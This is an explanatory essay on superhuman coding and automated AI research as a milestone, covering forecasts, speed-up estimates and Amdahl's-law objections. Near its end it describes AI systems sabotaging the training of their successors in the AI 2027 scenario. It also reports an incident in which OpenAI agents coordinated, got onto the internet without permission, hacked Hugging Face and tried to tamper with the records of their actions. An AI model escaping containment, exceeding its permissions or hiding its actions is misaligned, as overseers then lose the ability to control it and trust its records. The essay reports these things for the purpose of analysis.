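# Superhuman coding as an AI milestone: why automating AI research is treated as a pivotal threshold

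## What it means for AI to take over the work of building AI

Superhuman coding is a proposed milestone in AI development, reached when an AI system can do all the programming involved in AI research much faster and more cheaply than the best engineers at a leading AI company. It falls short of general intelligence, since such a system could still be poor at law or management. Forecasters and AI developers single it out because it would speed up the development of AI itself. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading developers widely believe automating their own research could have enormous consequences, but that hardly anyone in many other circles has heard of the idea. The paper came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think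 tank at Georgetown University.

AI 2027, a scenario about the next few years of AI, popularized the term "superhuman coder". Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a few colleagues published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company develops AI systems that do all its coding, and these help build systems that outperform people at every cognitive task within about a year. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has kept revising its forecasts and terminology, and most of the definitions in this debate come from the group.

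### The parts of AI research

AI research covers all the work of making AI systems better. Toner and colleagues include collecting data, inventing new algorithms and training methods, designing better chips and building tools for AI models to use. They also admit that nobody has a good, widely accepted picture of what the work consists of day to day. The simplest way to divide it is by the two main job titles at the big AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs, make things run more efficiently and assemble datasets.

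A small interview study cited by Toner and colleagues divides the work of building AI into six kinds: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Scientists do most of the hypothesis creation and design, engineers do most of the running and analysis, and everyone does the other two. Toner and colleagues also rank the work by how hard it looks to automate. Software and hardware engineering looks easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and finally strategy and leadership, which means choosing whole research directions. These levels overlap, since planning a large new software system can take more sophistication than carrying out a simple experiment.

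*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the background papers to AI 2027, divides research on AI software more coarsely, into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means having ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply, which requires a skill called research taste. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. "Coding" in this debate therefore includes nearly everything a research engineer does.

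Then there is computing power, or compute, which is not labour at all. An idea for a better AI usually has to prove itself by training a model, and that ties up expensive chips for hours or weeks. The chips that a company sets aside for testing ideas make up its experiment compute, as opposed to the chips that train or serve its finished models. (Companies also have to raise money, hire people and buy and manage the hardware. Progress depends on all of this too, though few people mean it when they talk about automating AI research.)

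For example, suppose two researchers at an AI company suspect that a language model would learn arithmetic from fewer examples if it saw the easy sums first.

1. One of them has the hunch, after reading about a similar effect elsewhere. Not coding.
2. They design a test: three pairs of small models, each pair trained on the same examples, with one model getting them in order of difficulty and the other getting them shuffled. They ask for a share of the company's chips. Not coding.
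3. They write a program that scores every example for difficulty and sorts the pile, and they alter the training software so that it respects the order. Coding.
4. A miniature trial run crashes after four minutes because of a mistake in the sorting. They fix it and try again. Coding, plus a little compute.
5. The six real training runs occupy the chips for most of a week. Somebody looks in now and then to see that nothing has broken. The looking-in counts as coding in the broad sense; the week is compute.
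6. They write a script that plots the results. Coding. Then they study the plot, where the ordered models are ahead in two pairs out of three, and argue about whether that means anything. Not coding.
7. They decide whether to drop the idea, repeat the test with larger models, or propose it for the company's next big system. Not coding.

Real companies run many such projects side by side. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of the company's compute goes into one large training run and the teams divide up the rest. Each team gets about one small training run a week, with miniature "warmup" runs in between to catch bugs. Teams test promising ideas at larger scale, and the ideas that succeed go into the large run. While one team writes code, the chips run other teams' experiments.

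An AI that did all the coding would shrink steps 3 and 4 and the first half of step 6 to almost nothing. It would not come up with the hunch or interpret the plot, and the six models would still require days of chip time.

### From a machine that surpasses us at everything to one that does research

The idea that machines might build better machines is about as old as the field of AI. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, gave it its classic form. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention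 people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, a prediction Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, but nobody did.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that is left implicit in the argument, which is that the process has to repeat. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work and therefore at building AI. Like other recent writers, Ord calls this process "recursive self-improvement". He deliberately uses the phrase loosely, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon peter out.

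Good's definition requires a machine that beats people at everything, but his argument depends on only one of those abilities, designing machines. A system that excelled at AI research but couldn't write poetry would serve the argument equally well. Forecasters took a while to build on this, and at first tried to predict a machine with general abilities directly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a short history of their methods. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted that machines would match people at about the time when they matched the brain's number of operations per second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much compute it would take to train something like a brain.

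Later models center on the automation of AI research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the GATE model from the research group Epoch split the research into many tasks and let AI take over a growing share of them, so that partial automation speeds up the arrival of full automation. The AI Futures Project builds on that work but bases its forecasts on measured performance on coding tasks instead of comparisons with the brain. Lifland explained the reasoning in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an interview podcast on AI risk. He said that the timing of AI research automation matters most because AI might improve very quickly afterwards, perhaps quickly enough to reach broadly superhuman ability soon. The group therefore forecasts the automation of coding first, then of the rest of AI research, and then the arrival of general intelligence.

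Coding comes first in that sequence because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect implementing experiments to be easier to automate than choosing them. There is plenty of code to train on, and code is easier to check. A program can be graded by whether it passes its tests, but it is much harder to judge whether a piece of research made a real contribution to its field, which makes research harder to train an AI on. They add that the AI systems of 2025 already helped more with coding than with choosing experiments.

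People disagree about whether today's AI tools are the early stages of Good's loop. Toner and colleagues met some observers who think they are and others who think the tools are more like the spreadsheet, which replaced a lot of paper while accountants stayed in charge of the work.

### Superhuman coder and automated coder

In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic), another of the AI 2027 background papers, gave an unusually exact definition of a superhuman coder. With 5% of the company's compute, the company that owns the AI system must be able to run 30 times as many copies of it (agents) as it has human research engineers. Each agent must on average finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured by time per finished task, so an agent may "think" slowly if it still finishes sooner. The agents must cover every human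 researcher's area of expertise, but having ideas and setting priorities are not part of the definition. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a middling researcher at a top AI company, but they did not require it.

A company with 300 research engineers would have 9,000 agents, 30 for each engineer. Each agent works 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so together they have the coding output of 270,000 copies of that engineer, or 900 for every engineer the company employs. One agent can finish in one day a job that would take the best engineer 30 working days. All the agents together must run on a twentieth of the company's compute. If the company owned a million AI chips, 50,000 would run the agents, between five and six chips each, and 950,000 would be left for training, experiments and customers.

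The figure of 270,000 is a total capacity, and its two factors of 30, one for speed and one for the number of agents, are not interchangeable. Extra speed helps even when each step has to wait for the one before, while extra agents help only where the work can be done in parallel. A company might not have 9,000 separate coding jobs worth doing.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project adopted a different headline milestone, the automated coder. The company may again spend 5% of its compute on running the AI, but now the AI, working without any human coders, only has to get the project's coding done as fast as the company's human coders would without AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project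 repeated this definition almost word for word in August 2026.

Lifland specified in the AXRP interview that the human staff in the comparison do not use AI and lose no time relearning how to work without it. People remain useful after the milestone, even though the company could do without them entirely.

For the company with 300 engineers, the bar drops from matching 270,000 copies of its best engineer to matching the 300 people it employs. Yet Lifland described the automated coder as only "a bit weaker", and the AI Futures Project described the superhuman coder as "somewhat stronger". A gap of at least 900 to 1 in output might take fairly little time to close, for two reasons. First, an AI that can replace the entire staff has to manage their hardest coding tasks, and Lifland expects that by the time it can, it will be much better than people at most of the others. Second, the cost of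 running an AI at a given level of ability has been falling fast. In April 2025, Lifland's middle estimate for getting from human cost and speed to the 30-by-30 standard was about seven months at the 2024 pace of progress, though his range ran from one month to four years.

Even Daniel Filan, the interviewer, who knows the field, at first thought the automated coder was harder to achieve than the superhuman coder. He had understood the superhuman coder as an AI that needs 30 copies running at 30 times human speed to equal the existing workforce. In fact, the AI has to equal a workforce in which every human has 30 copies, each running 30 times as fast.

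The forecasters have said little about why they switched. The AI Futures Project noted that the new milestone "has a weaker efficiency requirement", and Lifland mentioned various reasons without listing them. The structure of their newer model suggests the main one. The old definition combined whether AI can do every coding task with how cheaply and quickly it does them, and a company's AI might be able to do every task well before it met the efficiency requirements. The newer model tracks the growing efficiency of coding AI separately, so the definition no longer needs the two thirtyfold requirements. The automated coder milestone is reached when no coding task still requires a person. This definition is somewhat vague, since no company will ever face the choice between its engineers and its AI. When a reader objected to this, the AI Futures Project acknowledged the weakness and said that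 the alternatives had all seemed worse.

### The milestones above coding

Four more milestones follow, and the current definitions of all of them come from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the forecasters would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automate AI research completely, so that no human researcher is needed | Research taste equal to that of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher, on 1% of the company's compute; it must also be an automated coder |
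| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the best human AI researcher by a wide margin | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| General intelligence ("Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI") | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in today's United States |
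| Superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by a wide margin at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those same jobs at a level whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

Kokotajlo and Lifland loosened their definition of the superhuman AI researcher in the same way as their definition of the coder. They originally required it to do the job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents. It now has to match a staff of top researchers at their ordinary speed and number. Its share of compute is smaller than the coder's because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

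The "twice the lead" rule has a precise meaning for researchers. Write *s* for the number of standard deviations by which someone's skill exceeds the median of the company's researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher then satisfies

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)).

The scale sets the median researcher at zero. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 standard deviations above it. No human population includes anyone that far above the median, so the number expresses "far beyond anyone" in a way that doesn't depend entirely on personal judgment.

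General intelligence has more rival definitions than any other milestone, so the AI Futures Project mostly keeps "AGI" as a loose term for all of them and forecasts narrower milestones instead. Under its own definition, which also limits compute, the AI need not do all those remote jobs at once but must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the AI-relevant compute in the United States. The group also warns that its model links skill at AI research to skill at everything else only very roughly.

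Coding is part of AI research, so a superhuman AI researcher cannot arrive before a superhuman coder. But Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher, if coding were the last of the necessary skills that AI acquired.

There are three competing views of how much automating AI research would matter. On the first, it is a distinct threshold, because AI would then speed up the making of better AI, and most other advances would follow from that. On the second, automating the coding would speed up AI progress only modestly, because research would still have to wait for computing power and for people to decide what is worth trying. On the third, the milestone is not really separate from general intelligence, because an AI that could do the whole job of building AI would need most of the abilities that general intelligence requires.

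## The case for treating automated AI research as a threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March 2025 by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The AI Futures Project followed within weeks with the papers behind AI 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the newest version. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so this paper and the Forethought paper don't count as independent support for each other.

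The argument has five premises, and some are much better supported than others.

1. AI will take over AI research, and may do so before it takes over most other work. For coding, this is already happening. For the rest of research it is extrapolation.
2. Better software can go to work almost at once, while better chips take years. This is observed, with an exception for new models that need a long training run.
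3. Once AI can do the research, existing chips could run a research workforce far larger than the human one. This is arithmetic, but it depends on a guess about running costs.
4. Such a workforce would make AI progress several times faster. This is conjecture, based on small surveys and personal judgment.
5. Each better AI would enlarge the workforce that builds the next, so progress would keep speeding up. A weak version of this loop exists today. Nobody knows whether it would become strong enough.

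If all five hold, years of AI progress could fit into months, using chips that companies already own.

People who hold this view draw the line in slightly different places. Forethought draws it at AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies, which is close to the superhuman AI researcher. Chan and colleagues also mostly consider full automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland draw the line earlier, at the superhuman coder, because they expect it to speed up the remaining work so much that the superhuman researcher follows within months.

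### Why AI research might go first

Chan and colleagues give four reasons. AI research is mostly digital, so an AI doesn't need hands or a laboratory to do it. Success often has a clear measure, such as whether a change to the training software reaches the same performance with less compute. The company that automates its research first would gain a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's. They can study their own staff, whereas to automate accountancy they would have to find out how accountants spend their days.

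Kokotajlo and Lifland gave similar reasons in reply to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had argued that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate ordinary labour first. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the abilities are broad, but still expected AI research to be automated early because companies have the incentive and the data. They also noted that coding had already turned out to be one of the easiest jobs to automate.

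The evidence since then mostly favours them. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. If the recent trend continues, AI could manage projects of several months by mid-2028, though Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative.

The argument about measuring success is the weakest of the four, because success is easy to measure when making software more efficient but hard to measure when choosing what to study. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested training an AI researcher on exercises such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs of the six months after the AI's training data ends. They conceded that getting correct answers to grade these exercises against seems "really hard". But they added that some coding tasks have the same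 problem, since no simple test shows whether a program faithfully captures what a scientist wanted, and that whatever solved it for coding might also work for research.

### Why software can move faster than chips

Software here means everything except the hardware: algorithms, training data, code, and the tools that let a model act on a computer. It already accounts for a large part of AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that each year better chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on chips grows to about 2.5 times the previous year's level, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these multiply to a roughly tenfold yearly gain, equivalent to running last year's algorithms on ten times as many of last year's chips.

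A better algorithm can run on existing chips, while a new chip must first be designed, manufactured and installed in a data centre. Forethought therefore imagines freezing the supply of chips on the day AI becomes able to do all AI research, and works out what better software could achieve alone. Real companies would keep buying chips, so this assumption makes the case harder to prove.

Some software improvements reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, and others add new abilities. Forethought's examples are GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5, and GPT-4, which was a more capable model. Models that need less compute would let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and more capable models would give it better ones.

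The exception is a new model trained from scratch. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs take three months or more. Improving a finished model, or the tools around it, avoids much of this delay, but nobody knows how much progress such improvements can produce without a new base model.

### How large the workforce would be

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. So a company that trained an AI researcher would already have the chips to run a great many copies of it.

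Chan and colleagues put a number on this. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone, they estimate, can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that as one researcher's working day. Then

10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers,

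or 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses all its compute for running models on research, leaving none to serve customers. If the company gave 5% to research, as in the definition of the superhuman coder, it would have a million automated researchers, still hundreds of times its human staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a similar figure using a different method. They projected that the leading company in 2027 would own the equivalent of ten million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. With 5% of those, it would run 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher. The copies would do the work of 50,000 agents that are each 30 times as fast as the best human, which is equivalent to 1.5 million top researchers.

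A more serious problem is the assumption that an expert-level AI would need no more computation than today's AI. The 500,000 tokens are what models wrote while attempting the tasks, and an AI that matched an expert might have to write far more. Forethought considers a case in which the first AI researchers need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, roughly as many as a leading company already has.

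Forethought expects the costs to fall soon afterwards, and past price declines give some support for that. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take between about one year and a little over three. So the huge workforce might arrive some time after the first AI that can do the work.

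### How much faster research would go

A workforce a thousand times larger would not make progress a thousand times faster. Chan and colleagues argue that the gain could still be substantial, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove much about adding researchers, since a company that grew tenfold may run out of useful work for the new ones, whereas cutting nine in ten would remove people doing its most useful work. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. Its rough guess is that the new workforce might shorten this to a month or two, which would be only three to six times as fast.

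Kokotajlo and Lifland made more detailed estimates in April 2025. Their AI progress multiplier compares how fast a company makes software progress with and without AI, given the same chips and the same starting point. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it. Progress may still be less than five times as fast as it was in an earlier year, because people may have already found the easier ideas.

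The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimates what would follow if the company developing it got no more compute for training.

| Milestone | AI progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
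| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

At a steady multiplier of 5, the first four years of human work would take almost ten months. But the multiplier rises towards 25 as the AI improves, so the simulation gave a median of about four months. In total, by the middle estimates, 118 years of human research would take 13 months. The uncertainty was enormous, with an 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence from June 2027 to after 2100.

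The multiplier of 5 starts from coding that is about 100 times as fast. Most of this gain disappears, because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland then listed ways in which nearly instant coding would get more out of the same chips:

- Today a top team might go only 1.5 times as fast if it got all the company's experiment compute instead of a fifth, because chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With instant coding it might go five times as fast, so the company could concentrate its compute on the most urgent project. They estimated a gain of 1.5 to 3 times.
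- Teams could redesign their experiments to use less compute, for a gain of 1.2 to 2 times.
- The AI could check for bugs beforehand and stop a run once the answer was clear. At present even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. This brings another 1.2 to 2 times.
- More elaborate experiments could test several things at once, for 1.1 to 1.5 times.
- Copies of one AI might all have the same blind spots, which multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1.

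Together these come to about 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5 and called it a guess.

The same technique gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They used informal polls of researchers instead, adjusted by their own judgment. If everyone in the company worked 30 times as fast, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of what it was, so overall progress would be about 7 times as fast (30 times 22%). They guessed that 30 times as many workers would triple this, that making everyone as good as the best researcher would multiply it by 2.5, and that the lack of diversity would roughly halve it, giving a final estimate of 26.

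As a check, they used an earlier survey in which five current and former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would advance if everyone in the company had 30 copies working at 30 times human speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Doubling the average to count only software progress, and multiplying by 2.5 for skill, gave about 24.

The calculations that gave 26 and 24 both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends, so the agreement between the two results is less reassuring than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the rejected 417 also casts some doubt on the 5.

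The two highest multipliers have even less evidence to support them. In the survey of friends, the median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such median-to-best gaps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Another factor of 8, based mostly on judgment, raises it to 2,000.

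The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model in December 2025 and warned that the old one had relied heavily on intuition. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he thought the method's biggest weakness was the column of human-only times, because it is hard to know even how to ask people about them. He also gave a rough estimate from the new model that unlimited coding labour alone would make software progress at most about 15 times as fast, because the company would still have the same experiment compute and the same research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments.

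This is why research taste matters so much to people who expect very large speed-ups. Some critics cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. They argue that if AI can't help with a job that takes a tenth of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a better researcher may not need to repeat the slow job as often. Suppose an AI were brilliant at choosing experiments but no help with coding them. Each experiment would take as long as before, but if it taught the company three times as much, progress would triple.

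I find no flaw in the logic of that reply, so the disagreement is about how far an AI's research taste could exceed the best human's.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the room for improvement is very large, because researchers' abilities differ widely even within one company and show no sign of levelling off at the top. Nobody has yet measured an AI with better taste than the best people.

### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

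Feedback loops are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for instance, without causing explosive growth. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research could differ because the product itself would do more of the work. A faster chip speeds up only some of a chip designer's work, while a better AI researcher would speed up every part of AI research that AI had taken over, which after full automation would be all of it. They calculate that even at today's pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

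Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the loop to have its largest effects if AI can fully automate AI research. They think a weaker form is plausibly under way, with AI helping to create training data for its successors. They also warn that real-world growth usually slows long before it becomes explosive, and that nobody knows when automated AI research would slow.

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes simply take time. They think the loop could overcome all four, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they have no direct evidence on the last. They also say that productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would require.

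The threshold could matter even if the feedback loop weakened over time. In one of Forethought's examples, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year after full automation, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. That is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which includes gains from more and better chips. So if a government stopped all growth in computing power once AI could do all AI research, AI might still improve for a year at roughly today's rate.

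### Why it would matter before general intelligence exists

An AI used only for research inside a company can change how AI develops before the public has access to it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland told AXRP, the leading company's internal AI is often at least a few months ahead of anything outsiders can see.

Chan and colleagues worry first that society would have too little time to adapt. Very fast progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but it would also bring forward biological attacks, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. Defences would not always keep up. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital.

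This worry depends on the fourth and fifth premises, because time would not be unusually short without a large acceleration. Chan and colleagues also say that AI might become superhuman at a few subjects long before it is superhuman at everything, and that experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow the arrival of new technologies even then.

The second worry, about human oversight, applies even if AI speeds up research much less. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and may eventually lose the expertise to recognize it. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend could then sabotage the training of its successors. This happens in the AI 2027 scenario, where AI systems run the whole research process and train the next generation to share their goals instead of the company's.

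Chan and colleagues cite no real case of an AI corrupting its successor in this way, but they do cite one of AI systems escaping their intended limits. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that containment of 2026 AI systems can fail, though it involved security tests rather than automated research.

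Finally, Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would concentrate power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful organization only while it can't vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A country with a small lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, leaders who had automated the work of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

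How much power became concentrated would depend on how quickly others caught up. Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve the balance of power, and cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by about four months. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and the others still took four months to catch up, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

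## The case that automated coding alone would speed AI up only modestly

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast. Many people who agree that AI may soon do nearly all the coding think that guess is much too high, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, check results and decide what to do next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University hold such a view, which they call "AI as Normal Technology". Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who developed their views at Epoch AI, put more weight on the supply of computing power.

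All of them think AI is important. Narayanan compares it to the industrial revolution. Erdil and Besiroglu expect an economy that doubles every year or two, according to the description of the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial stake in that forecast.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest argument for a modest effect is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the time goes to one kind of work, and that work becomes *s* times as fast, then

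overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent coding, AI that makes the coding 30 times as fast would cut those 40 days to 1.33. The other 60 days would stay the same, so the project would take 61.33 days, making it 1.63 times as fast. Instant coding would save only another 1.33 days, bringing the total to 60 days and the overall speedup to 1.67 times.

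| Share of time spent coding | Coding 30 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5 |

Automating coding alone could make AI research five times faster only if coding takes up at least 80% of the research time. Nobody has published a good measurement of the actual share. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of software engineering, which is a somewhat different job from AI research.

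Steve Newman, a co-author of the CSET workshop report, used Amdahl's law to argue against the AI 2027 forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He pointed out that AI research includes many jobs besides running experiments, such as cleaning data and designing safety tests, and that some would be harder to automate than others. He wrote that in practice the law often becomes a limit when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, whereas the forecast's multipliers go up to 2,000.

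In the discussion under his essay, Newman conceded that he had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher must by definition do all of the researchers' work, so human labour can't limit the forecast's multiplier of 25, although this requirement also makes the milestone harder to reach. Human labour could still limit the multiplier of 5, because a superhuman coder may not be good at choosing experiments.

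### What researchers do when code is cheap

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. But if code took little effort to write, they would choose different projects. A team that used to test one way of sorting its training examples might test ten, or build a tool that stops hopeless runs early.

In a note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Kwa (2026) works out how much difference this makes. His simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

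research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they produce *M* times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by a factor of *M*^β. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. With β at one half, which is roughly the median of the answers Kwa gets when he asks people, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. Amdahl's law would give only 1.78 for coding that is eight times as fast.

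The eightfold rise is also evidence against fixed proportions. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double the number of projects they finished, and so at most double the code they wrote. Since they wrote eight times as much, either the proportions have changed or much of the new code is of little use.

Kwa's estimate of the gain in output barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces it poorly, researchers must have moved most of their coding time to other work, so the eightfold rise in code implies that coding became about 23 times as fast, and output rises by a factor of 2.75. If code replaces it easily, researchers must now spend nearly all their time coding, so coding became only about four times as fast, and output rises by a factor of 3.07.

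The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task, though the estimate is very uncertain. After correcting for the extra lines and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa gets between 1.84 and 2.08. People also write code they don't need, because it has become easy and fun. For example, Kwa's colleagues built a tool that diagrams how the tasks in a project depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand. He still settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, but says that others at METR disagree.

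The reply is right that fixed shares understate the gain, but how much they understate it depends on how much the extra code is worth. The Cobb-Douglas formula also fails at the extreme, because it gives infinite output for infinite code.

### Experiments, training runs, review and decisions

Even if researchers produced 2.5 times as much, AI would not improve 2.5 times as fast, because experiments need chips. Tom Davidson describes this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, though he doubts that the need for chips would stop such an explosion. Researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, so beyond some point, having more AI systems write code doesn't help. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett add that AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest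 software progress of the kinds of software they compared, each about three- to fourfold a year. They acknowledge that the similarity between these rates can't show how far extra thinking could replace extra chips.

Ryan Greenblatt offers a rough way to convert faster staff into faster progress in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, named after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. He estimates that

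speed of research progress = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Staff who work four times as fast on the same chips would then make research progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and he thinks the one on staff could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

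For the project that was 40% coding, Kwa's formula implies that coding 30 times as fast makes the researchers 3.9 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula converts that productivity gain into 2.1 times the research progress and 1.7 times the overall progress. The 1.7 is close to the Amdahl's law result. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5 leaves out larger training runs, so it should be compared with the 2.1. However, the 2.1 doesn't account for the 30 agents per engineer that their superhuman coder would also provide.

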